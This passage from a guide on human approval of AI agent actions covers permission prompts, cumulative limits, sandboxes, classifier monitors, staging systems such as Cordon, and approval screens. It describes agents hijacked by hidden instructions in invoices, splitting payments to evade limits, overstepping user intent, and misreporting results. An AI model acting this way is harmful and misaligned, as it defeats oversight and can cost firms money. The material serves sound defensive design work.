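If the manager had only those 24 minutes for all 60 writes, each would get 24 seconds, and invoice 7731 would get no more attention than a corrected cost code. The manager might not spend even that long. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They were supervising a simulation with no real money, but a firm that wants three-minute reviews has to plan for them.

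A firm can also reduce the number of approval prompts by making actions less dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, fell by 84% when commands could run without approval inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off working area. The payments agent could work on a copy of the supplier list, where its edits affect nothing until someone transfers them to the real list. A sandbox only helps if the firm has closed it off correctly.

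### Small payments that add up

Even eight reviews a day may seem too many if most of the payments are for stationery. The firm might then create a *standing grant*, which is a stored approval for a class of future actions. The grant could cover invoices under €500 to accounts the firm has paid before.

But a limit on each payment does not limit the total. Twenty-five payments of €496 come to €12,400, the amount of invoice 7731, and none of them would need the manager's approval. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may find that smaller payments go through, so this can happen without fraud. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* warns of a purchasing agent with a $1,000 limit that splits a $5,000 purchase into five calls, or hands it to another agent with a larger budget.

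The firm therefore needs a *cumulative limit* beside the limit per payment. Before the gate makes a payment without asking, it checks that

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *C*

where *S* is the total already paid under the grant in the past 24 hours, *R* is the total of such payments still in progress, *a* is the new payment and *C* is the limit. If *C* is €2,000, four payments of €496 go through, and the fifth waits for the manager, who should see the other four alongside it. Payments whose outcome is unknown count towards *R*, because the money may have left.

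Without *R*, agents working in parallel could exceed the limit. If €450 of the limit remains and two agents each propose €300 at the same moment, both proposals pass a check of *S* alone, and together they exceed the limit by €150. The gate has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single step, so that only €150 is left when it checks the second request.

The 24-hour limit should apply to a rolling period, because a limit that resets at midnight allows twice the amount within a few minutes. Someone patient could still take €1,984 a day, or nearly €60,000 in a month, so the firm should add a monthly limit. The firm should also count the total across all its agents, as well as per supplier, so that no one can get round the limit by splitting the work between agents.

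Adding up amounts does not help when the harm comes from what the data contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. As with the unreviewed software release, the final call looks harmless on its own.

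Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data each file came from. In their tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of cases in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A firm would still want a person to look at anything sent outside the firm that contains data from restricted records.

### Fixed rules or a second model

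Most of the rules so far compare stored values, which ordinary code can do. A second language model could instead read each proposed action and judge how risky it is.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, an auditor can read them, and the wording of an invoice cannot change a comparison between two numbers. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* therefore says hard limits must stay outside the model, so that they still apply if an attacker misleads it. The drawback is that somebody has to write rules for situations nobody has seen yet. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that twelve enforced their rules without relying on an AI's judgment, but none fully combined this with formally defined rules and little effort for the user. They also note that attackers can adapt to models used as guards.

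Approval rules are much harder to write for a coding agent than for a payments agent, because a payment call states its amount and destination. A shell command, an instruction typed to the operating system, may run other code whose effects don't appear in the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In a project with a different configuration file, the same command deletes the source code.

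The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox first and gives a second model the results. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, which included both rule checkers and models. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. For shell commands, the information a judge receives seems to matter more than whether the judge is a rule or a model. A firm cannot use this method for bank transfers, because a trial run of a real transfer would send the money.

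Anthropic uses a second model on a large scale in Claude Code's "auto mode", which allows reads and edits within the project by fixed rules and sends riskier actions to a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the counterpart for its coding agent Codex, does give the reviewing model the agent's visible updates and tool results, which provide more context but also more text that could mislead it.

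In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. An agent can misinterpret a yes in the chat in the same way.

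Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more favorable results from a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the test gives little evidence of what auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because Auto-review cut the rate of successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

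For the payments agent, fixed rules should decide everything that involves money or bank details. A second model can still be useful if it can only move an action into a stricter class. For example, it might flag odd wording in an invoice and refer a €300 payment to the manager for approval. If it misses something, the fixed limits still apply.

### What people do with many prompts

Claude Code users accept almost every permission prompt. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93% and later, in August 2026, a rate of 97%. It did not say how many users or which months either figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

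A high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless, since a perfectly careful user would accept 97% of proposed actions if 97% of them were fine. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others, though they may also reject plans as a matter of taste. Stronger evidence that attention varies comes from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

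According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), followed interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the rate of full automatic approval was about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750 or more. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or those who disliked working with it may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions. According to the study, Claude Code also asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have been changing a setting they had never wanted.

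Studies from outside Anthropic found similar results. Among Salerno and colleagues' 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 participants before a study of permission prompts, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Because these reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

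Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. Yan compared three arrangements with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action, another saw only the ten that a model had flagged, and the third wrote their own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the second blocked 53.9%, although the model had flagged all seven. The group that wrote rules blocked about 40%.

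The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, but the experiment cannot show this. Eighteen actions are also too few to produce the fatigue of a working day, and Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment. Still, the result is a good reason for the firm to set the classes itself rather than let each employee choose.

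Pollishetty and Cargill reached a compatible conclusion in simulations that assumed each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

### Approve each action, or supervise the results

People who build these systems disagree about what to conclude from this. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* argues that each approval should cover an exact action, be checked against the current state of the records, and have an expiry time. It argues that a general permission such as "allow this agent" is too broad to control anything, and that "approval fatigue is a control failure, not a reason to remove boundaries". The guide would let limited reads and internal drafts run without a prompt, but would require a person to approve every change to a firm's official records. In the illustration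 above, a person would again have to review most or all of the 52 small writes, which would bring back something close to the three-hour day.

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues against requiring a person to approve every action. It says such approval can become "a ritual without meaning" and gives a false impression that somebody is accountable. It recommends that people set limits, check the outcomes and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. In its example, an agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. within set limits, and an employee reviews the full record in the morning. At another company, a badly built agent fixes a similar fault but makes three other changes, which nobody notices because its limits did not require it to report them.

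Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers also oppose requiring human approval for every action, because they expect it to slow people down without making them safer. They point to experienced users, who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes, the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9% with experience. Anthropic and Extreme Networks both sell products that benefit from fewer interruptions, so their arguments should be checked, though this doesn't make them wrong.

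Both sides want enforced limits and good records. They mostly disagree about whether a person should review an action within those limits before or after it happens. Reviewing it afterwards works if the person can still correct any mistake. A network engineer can often reverse a bad setting the next morning, and a clerk can correct a cost code later in the day. But by the time a finance manager reviews yesterday's payments, a fraudster may have emptied the account. Even Anthropic, which has made automatic review its default, advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

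The evidence against approval prompts also comes largely from coding sessions with dozens or hundreds of prompts. It is a strong argument against asking the manager to approve all 60 writes, but a much weaker one against asking her to approve eight payments, with three minutes for each.

A firm that starts with strict approval rules will want to relax them later for some classes of action, as the TechRadar piece recommends. It should not stop asking about an action only because the manager always approves it. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the manager was tired. Before the firm stops requiring approval for a type of payment, it should have someone other than the manager check a sample of past payments against the invoices and the suppliers' confirmed bank details.

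## Staging an action before it takes effect

Once the rules have put an action in the "approved" class, the system has to hold it until the approver decides. The simplest methods only store a description of the action. More demanding ones let the agent continue its task as if it had already acted. The methods also differ in what the approver can see and in whether the action carried out after she approves is the same one she saw.

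| Method | What the approver sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The finished payment or message, as the service holds it | Somebody may edit it before it goes out |
| Dry run | A forecast of what the agent would do | The real run may do something else |
| Saved plan | The list of changes that the software will then make | Some values are unknown until it makes them |
| Pull request | Every changed line beside the old one | Other people can already read it |
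| Delayed send | Often nothing, unless she looks in time | Silence counts as consent |
| Private copy of the files (*shadow state*) | The differences between the copy and the original | It covers only data that the staging software controls |
| Queue of outgoing effects (*outbox*) | The exact messages and orders that are waiting | Later steps cannot use their results yet |

### Drafts, dry runs and saved plans

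Many services already offer drafts. Revolut, a financial company, lets a customer's software create a payment draft that specifies the receiver, the amount, the currency and a reference such as an invoice number. According to Revolut's *Payment drafts*, nothing happens to the draft until somebody sends it for processing in the Revolut Business app. If the customer has set an approval rule, the payment then waits as "Pending review" until a designated approver checks the details stored by Revolut and accepts the payment in the app.

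Revolut's *Start building* lists separate permissions for the keys that software uses. A key with WRITE can issue payment drafts, but only one with PAY can start a transaction. A payments agent with a WRITE key could therefore prepare invoice 7731 without being able to pay it. But WRITE also allows changes to counterparties, the stored details of the people and firms the account pays. A misled agent could presumably register a fraudster's account under the supplier's name and then draft an ordinary-looking payment to it. It is safer for the commit gate to hold the WRITE key too, and accept only draft requests from the agent.

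Software can also edit the payments in an existing draft, including one that an employee created in the app. A manager who reads a draft on Monday should therefore reread it before sending it on Thursday.

A *dry run* goes through a task without making any of its changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version in which the agent simulates its plan and shows the predicted changes for the user to approve or modify. GitHub offers dry runs in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on shared code projects, which entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent completes its analysis, but the software skips every write and produces a preview instead. For a new *issue* (a bug report or task), the preview contains the title, text, labels and assigned people. For a file upload, it contains only names and sizes, so a reviewer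 could not use it to check the file's contents.

GitHub suggests running a new workflow in this mode, adjusting the agent's instructions until the previews look right, and then switching the mode off. After that, the agent generates new output on each run, which may differ from anything in the previews. A dry run is therefore useful for testing an agent but poorly suited to approving an action. If the finance manager approved a dry run of invoice 7731 and the agent then ran again for real, the second run could pick a different account, much as it could if the manager had approved the action in the chat.

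A saved plan lets a team apply the same changes it reviewed. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up servers and other computing infrastructure from a written description, works out what it has to create, change or destroy, and can save that list in a file. In an example from HashiCorp, the output ends with the command to run to "perform exactly these actions". HashiCorp's *Command* page on `apply` explains that without the file, Terraform makes a new plan and prompts for approval of that one. A team that reviews a plan and later forgets to use the file may therefore get different changes. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, according to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum.

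Even a saved plan has blanks, such as the identifier of a server that does not exist yet, which the plan shows as "(known after apply)". HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that overstated the changes, listing two when Terraform made only one, because Terraform could not determine beforehand whether the second was necessary. Overstated changes waste a little of the approver's time, but a blank in an important field, such as the account a payment goes to, is a reason to refuse the plan.

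### Pull requests and delayed sends

Programmers have long staged code changes in *pull requests*. The author puts the change on a *branch*, a parallel version of the code, and reviewers see each changed line beside the old one. The shared version doesn't change until somebody merges the branch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives each of an agent's pull requests its own branch and an independent set of changes, so a reviewer should be able to accept one and decline another.

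But opening a pull request is already an action. Everyone with access to the project can read it, and if the project is public, anyone can. If the agent has copied a customer's password into the code, declining the merge does not make the password secret again.

With a delayed send, the action goes ahead at a set time unless somebody stops it. Email programs that offer "undo send" for a few seconds work this way. The method takes none of the approver's time, which suits a routine reminder to a customer. It is a poor substitute for approval, because the action goes ahead even if the manager is on a plane and hasn't seen the notice.

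A delay is more useful after a real approval. Revolut's drafts can include a future payment date, but the date only takes effect once somebody has sent the draft for processing and any approver the firm requires has accepted it. The finance manager could approve invoice 7731 on Thursday for payment on Friday and have a day to change her mind.

### Private copies and outboxes

An agent that repairs a program cannot stop for approval after each edit, because it has to run the edited program to find out whether the repair works. Shadow state gives the agent a private copy of the files, where its edits take effect without changing the originals. The approver sees how the copy differs from the originals, and her approval applies those changes to the originals.

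Copying a large project for every task would be slow. *Copy-on-write* avoids this by letting the agent read the original files and making a private copy of a file only when the agent first changes it. Wang (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system that works this way. In preliminary tests, it created a private workspace in under 350 microseconds, however large the original was, and transferred small changes back in under a millisecond. Several agents can try different repairs in separate workspaces, and the first to commit invalidates the others. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) also uses copy-on-write to avoid full copies, noting that the Git feature usually used to make separate copies duplicates every file and suits text better than databases or large design files.

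Working on a private copy of the files does not stop an agent from sending an email. Outgoing actions need an outbox, a queue where they wait until a separate component releases them. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read from GitHub, and when it asks to create an issue, the tool it calls just writes the request to a file. A separate job with write access then reads the file, checks each request against set limits, removes malicious links and similar content from the text, and carries out whatever passes. By default, one run may create one issue and add three labels, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* applies the same method to outside services and gives an example that posts a comment to the note-taking service Notion. The agent never holds the keys needed to carry out these requests, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers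 wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets".

In normal operation, fixed rules release the requests in GitHub's queue without human review. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. It also notes that an agent could still write something plausible but inappropriate within the limits. A firm that wants recorded approval for some of these actions could add an approval step between the file of requests and the job that executes them, which already have different permissions.

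### Cordon, step by step

Shadow state and an outbox each hold back one kind of effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two and checks everything the agent has prepared before any of it takes effect.

In one example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which happen to contain an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the engineers on duty in Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is reasonable on its own. A filter could search the Slack message for the key, but it would miss the key if an earlier command had encoded the text.

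Cordon intercepts each call just before the harness would normally run it. By then the tool, input values and destination are known, but the call has not taken effect. Any call with a side effect must carry the identifier of a *semantic transaction*, which groups everything the agent does for one delegated task. Retries and later turns of the conversation belong to the same transaction, while a new task or a change in the agent's authority starts another. Without this grouping, the Slack message could look unrelated to the log that the agent read ten steps earlier.

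Cordon then tracks where information came from. It gives every result an identifier and records a link when the agent uses that result in a later step. For the outage, the links run from the log to the summary to the Slack message. The summary counts as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it. Cordon builds these links from the calls themselves, not from the model's account of what it used. The links are probably hardest to get right when the model rewords something in its own text, because no separate program performs that step. A cautious system could treat everything the model writes after reading the log as derived from the log, but that would cause many false alarms.

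The note on how to fix the fault goes into shadow state, so the agent reads its new version while everyone else still sees the old files. The Slack message goes into the outbox with its destination, links to earlier results, approval status and an idempotency key. Cordon tries out shell commands in a sandbox, much as Caper does. It copies the working folder, adds the agent's pending edits, runs the command in the copy and treats any changed files as further pending edits. Commands have no network access unless the tool's description declares a need for it, and then they can reach only a list of permitted addresses.

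All of this belongs to the first of three phases, *prepare*. In the second, *validate*, Cordon examines the whole transaction. In the third it either *commits* or *aborts*. The condition for committing is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

where *T* is the transaction, *E* its outgoing effects, and *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions. *C*ₜ stands for the constraints at time *t*, which are the user's current intent, the authority the agent has been given, and the firm's policy. Cordon may therefore commit only if the transaction satisfies the constraints as they are now, no outgoing effect has left, and it can still undo every local change.

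In the outage example, validation finds a path from a log containing a secret to a Slack channel. If nobody has authorized that channel to receive such data, Cordon aborts, cancelling the message and discarding the note. The agent then has to redo the note, even though it may have been fine. If the policy calls for a person's approval instead, the message stays in the outbox, and approval covers only that action, to that destination, within a set time. When Cordon commits, it moves the approved files into the real folder as a unit. It releases messages separately because it cannot take them back if a later one fails.

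*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles reversible actions differently. In its example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and holds only the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and deletes the email. The agent gets real confirmation numbers, but the hotel has received a booking that nobody approved and may charge a fee to cancel it. Cordon's approach seems better for actions that need a person's approval, since these shouldn't take effect until that person decides.

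Atomix also depends on each tool being labelled correctly. In a test with a real mail and message server, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 that belonged to failed or abandoned work. A method that acts first and offsets mistakes afterwards released 80% of the invalid messages. But when the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix released 60% of the invalid messages, because it never applied the gate that should have held them.

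Some systems that use the word "transaction" do not control what the agent may do. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that keeps only the steps that pass validation and discards the rest. The checks test whether the evidence supports a result, and rely partly on the model's confidence. This may well improve an analysis, but the model's confidence in the results does not authorize the agent to send them to a customer.

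### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. Each workflow paired one of nine categories of existing defence with one of five kinds of harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. When the agent ran without protection, all 45 ended in a harmful action. Adapters that the researchers modelled on the existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in advance.

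In one case, the agent was investigating a fault in an online checkout and ran a helper script mentioned in a setup note. The request looked routine, but the script added data to the computer's settings for remote logins. A check of the command's text would have found little sign of this. Cordon ran the script on a copy, so the change appeared as a pending edit to a sensitive file, and Cordon blocked it.

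The comparison favours Cordon more than a test on a firm's own workload would. The same researchers wrote the workflows and the imitations of rival defences, and the five kinds of harm closely match the rules that Cordon enforces. Each imitation also appears to have been tested on only the five workflows in its own category, so the 14 is not the score of any one product, and a firm that combined several defences might stop more. All the runs used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The perfect score is decent evidence that the mechanism works on the harms its designers had in mind, but much weaker evidence about other harms.

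The tests of undoing a failed step used no language model. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the interrupted task could continue every time. Git's ordinary command for restoring files took 10.99 milliseconds, and no task could continue afterward. It left a median of 73 differences behind, mostly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. A more thorough pair of Git commands succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because it does the bookkeeping earlier. Including the failed step and the check that the task could continue, Cordon took 179 milliseconds, while the Git methods took 100 to 111.

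Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it, even though Cordon's own work accounted for over a fifth of the measured time. Much of the saving came from stopping harmful runs before the model had finished them, so a firm whose agent mostly does harmless work shouldn't expect the same saving.

Including approval waits, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the approver approved everything, 23.6 seconds when the approver refused risky actions, and 31.1 seconds when the answers were mixed. Under these three policies, the 45 workflows produced 45, 36 and 40 approval requests, respectively. That is about one request per workflow, but every workflow contained something harmful, so the count can't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. Judging by these figures, an approval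 took only 12 or 13 seconds. A finance manager who spends three minutes on a payment would add far more time than Cordon saves.

Cordon did not seem to interfere with harmless tasks. On part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work with shell commands, it completed every task both with and without Cordon.

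### What staging cannot hold back

Cordon runs reads immediately, because the agent needs the results to decide what to do next. But a read can disclose information. A hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the payments agent to open a web address that contains the firm's bank balance, which the site's owner would then see in its access log. Even a legitimate query to an outside service that checks account names reveals whom the firm is about to pay. The result of a read also goes to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. These disclosures happen before validation starts, so the firm has to decide whether to allow reads that send information out before they run, as it does with outgoing messages.

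An outbox can hold a call to a service that offers no preview, but it can only show the approver what the firm will ask for, which may differ from what the service will do. For example, a booking site might add a fee. Cordon relies on a description of what each tool reads, writes and sends. If a tool has no description, Cordon either rejects the call or lets it through and records a violation. A firm should have Cordon reject such calls if they move money.

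A firm cannot count on being able to undo an action it did not stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined provide any way to roll back changes.

Holding several outgoing actions together does not guarantee that all of them will happen. Suppose the outbox contains a payment and an email telling the supplier about it. If the mail server fails after the payment goes out, the supplier is paid but not notified. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software above the level of the tools cannot prevent this unless the outside services support a joint commit, and most do not. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out. It makes sense to send the payment first, because a late email does less harm than an email about a payment that never went out.

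Staging an action is awkward when later steps need its result. For example, a bank issues a reference number only after it accepts a payment, so an agent can't quote the number in an email while the payment is still staged. A designer can give the agent a placeholder or split the task.

A placeholder lets the agent continue as though it had the result of a staged action. GitHub lets an agent refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet by a temporary identifier that starts with `aw_`. The job that creates the issue then replaces this identifier with the real issue number. In the current version, each queued action also has an identifier, which GitHub uses to order the actions. A later action can list an earlier one under `depends-on`, so that it runs only if the earlier one succeeded. The approver can see the whole set of actions at once, with placeholders marking the results that don't exist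 yet.

This works as long as the agent only has to copy the value. It fails when the agent needs the value to decide what to do, for instance when the next step depends on whether the bank accepted the payment. The task then has to end at the payment, and a second task has to start from the real result. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from a software consultancy, recommends this for GitHub's system, where queued actions run only after the workflow has ended. Splitting the task means the agent doesn't have to guess the result, but the manager may have to approve twice, and the work is left unfinished in between.

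Placeholders carry another risk. When Atomix holds an email, it returns an acknowledgment that the email is "queued", which a model might treat as "sent". A payments agent that made this mistake could tell the supplier that the money was on its way. This is harmless if the message to the supplier also goes into the outbox and depends on the payment. If the agent can send messages freely, the supplier is promised a payment that the finance manager has not approved.

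### Invoice 7731, with nothing sent

For the payments agent, an outbox is enough, because the task changes no files that need a private copy. The agent calls `create_payment`, and the gate stores the call without contacting the bank. The gate then looks up the last payment that the firm completed to this supplier. Suppose that was €11,900 for invoice 7402. The staged record would look something like this:

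```
                 LAST PAYMENT     STAGED PAYMENT
Invoice          7402             7731
Amount           EUR 11,900.00    EUR 12,400.00
Account          ...0932          ...4471   (different)
Sent to bank     yes              no
```

The amounts are too close to raise suspicion, and the only striking difference is the account. The gate has to take the old account from the completed payment. Comparing the new payment with the supplier's current record would show no difference, because somebody had changed the record to 4471 the day before.

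The email to the supplier is queued after the payment, with a placeholder for the bank's reference number. The agent receives the response "queued" and moves on to the next invoice, while the firm's books still show invoice 7731 as unpaid. If the manager refuses, the gate cancels both entries, and neither the bank nor the supplier learns that the agent prepared them.

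## Putting the decision to the approver

The gate is now holding a payment until the finance manager answers. She has not followed the agent's work, and she may read the request on her phone while travelling. She will judge the payment by what is in the request, so it has to include anything that could change her decision.

### What the approver has to see

For almost any action, the approver needs to know which system or record it affects, the record's current state, exactly what would change, which effects are irreversible, and why the agent proposes the action. If money or data would leave the firm, she also needs to know the amount and the recipient. *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, a commentary by the behavioral scientist Tsipursky, gives a similar list. He objects to prompts such as "Continue with agent action", which give the approver nothing to judge.

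A raw command, such as the `python3 setup.py` quoted in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, often doesn't help the approver decide, because its text doesn't show what the command will do.

Everything on the approval screen except the agent's reason should come from the staged action and the firm's own records, because a model's summary can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a browser agent. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. If the gate builds the screen from the stored call it will later send, the screen and the call cannot differ in this way.

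The agent has to supply the reason, since no record contains it. The reason belongs at the bottom of the screen, labeled as unchecked. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

### The screen for invoice 7731

```
PAYMENT REQUEST          No answer by Friday 17:00 means no payment

Pay            EUR 12,400.00
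To account     ...4471   NEW: the last payment went to ...0932
For            invoice 7731 (unpaid, matches an order)
Last payment   EUR 11,900.00 for invoice 7402

New account    Entered by a clerk the day before this request,
               after an email
Phone check    None on record
Cannot undo    Once the bank has sent the money, the firm may
               never get it back

Agent's reason (not checked):
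"Invoice 7731 is due and matches the order."

[ Reject ]   [ Ask ]   [ Send to a colleague ]   [ Approve ]
```

A real screen would also show the supplier's name and both account numbers in full. When the manager phones the supplier, she should ask for the new number rather than read it out, because it is too easy for somebody to answer "yes, that's right".

A list of only the completed checks would look reassuring, because the invoice exists, the order matches and the amount is normal. The line about the phone check is included because that check matters more, and nobody has made it.

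The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some support for showing gaps like this. Twelve people judged an agent's finished answers using three displays. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements plus the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

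Diagrams of an agent's steps seem to help reviewers when an error is visible in the workflow's structure, as *From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports. In another of the paper's tasks, the agent had treated a fictional place on a CV as a European location, which is a wrong value inside a normal-looking step. Invoice 7731 has the same kind of problem, so the manager's screen shows values instead of a flowchart.

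### Where the request goes, and who answers it

The quickest place to ask for approval is the chat where the task began, but the agent can write anything there, including a convincing imitation of the approval screen. A page or app that the gate controls avoids this problem, but the approver has to switch to it. Tempo, a company that built its own approval system for software changes, made speed a goal because people tend to bypass security controls that make everyday work painful. For a payment, the separate page is worth the few extra seconds it takes to open.

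The person who set the task is the right one to ask what it meant, such as whether it included the credit note, but someone else may need to approve the payment. The accounts clerk lacks the authority, and if the clerk entered the new account after reading the fraudster's email, they would be checking their own mistake. Someone using an agent on their own inbox can reasonably fill both roles.

The finance manager was away from Monday to Thursday, so the firm also needs a deputy. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a defined time window for each review and a way to pass the review to somebody else when the usual reviewer is unavailable. The deputy needs the same authority over payments as the manager. The gate should choose the deputy from a fixed list, because an agent that could pick its own approver might learn who approves requests most readily.

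In a longer task, the firm must also decide when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the tradeoff. Reviewing every action takes a fixed amount of time, while leaving a single review to the end may mean searching a long time for the mistake and then repeating the work. The best interval between reviews depends on how accurate the agent is and how long each step takes. The choice is easier for actions that nobody can undo, because the review has to come first.

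### When two people have to approve

Suppose the finance manager can approve payments of up to €25,000 alone, and larger ones also need a director's approval. If each of them independently caught 40% of bad payments, together they would catch 1 − 0.6² = 64%. They would probably catch fewer, because both read the same screen and the director may sign just because the manager has.

The gate can reduce this problem by hiding each person's answer until both have decided. The firm can also give them different jobs, so that the manager phones the supplier while the director confirms that the goods arrived. Both approvals must cover the same version of the payment, so any edit cancels both. A single refusal stops the payment. The gate must also check that the approvals come from two different people, neither of whom set the task.

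A firm could also base the threshold on something other than the amount, for example by requiring two approvals for the first payment after a supplier changes its bank account. Invoice 7731 would then need the director's approval too. That seems reasonable for a payment of €12,400, provided that suppliers don't change banks often.

### Approve, edit, reject or ask

Some people want to do more than approve or reject an action. Four of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. About half could accept each action, comment on it, or replace it with their own. They replaced actions 445 times and commented before an action ran only 91 times.

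Edits can also do harm. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it ran. In an alarm-clock task where the plan was already correct, editing reduced correct results from 95% to 75% when the assistant then carried out the plan alone. An approver's edit should therefore return the action to "proposed", as any other edit does.

A rejection should include a reason, and the gate should block an identical request until a relevant fact changes. "Ask" keeps the payment on hold while the manager gets an answer. Her question about the new account should go to the clerk or the supplier, because the agent has only the email and the records. Tsipursky also wants a visible way to pass the decision to somebody with different authority, which the "Send to a colleague" button provides.

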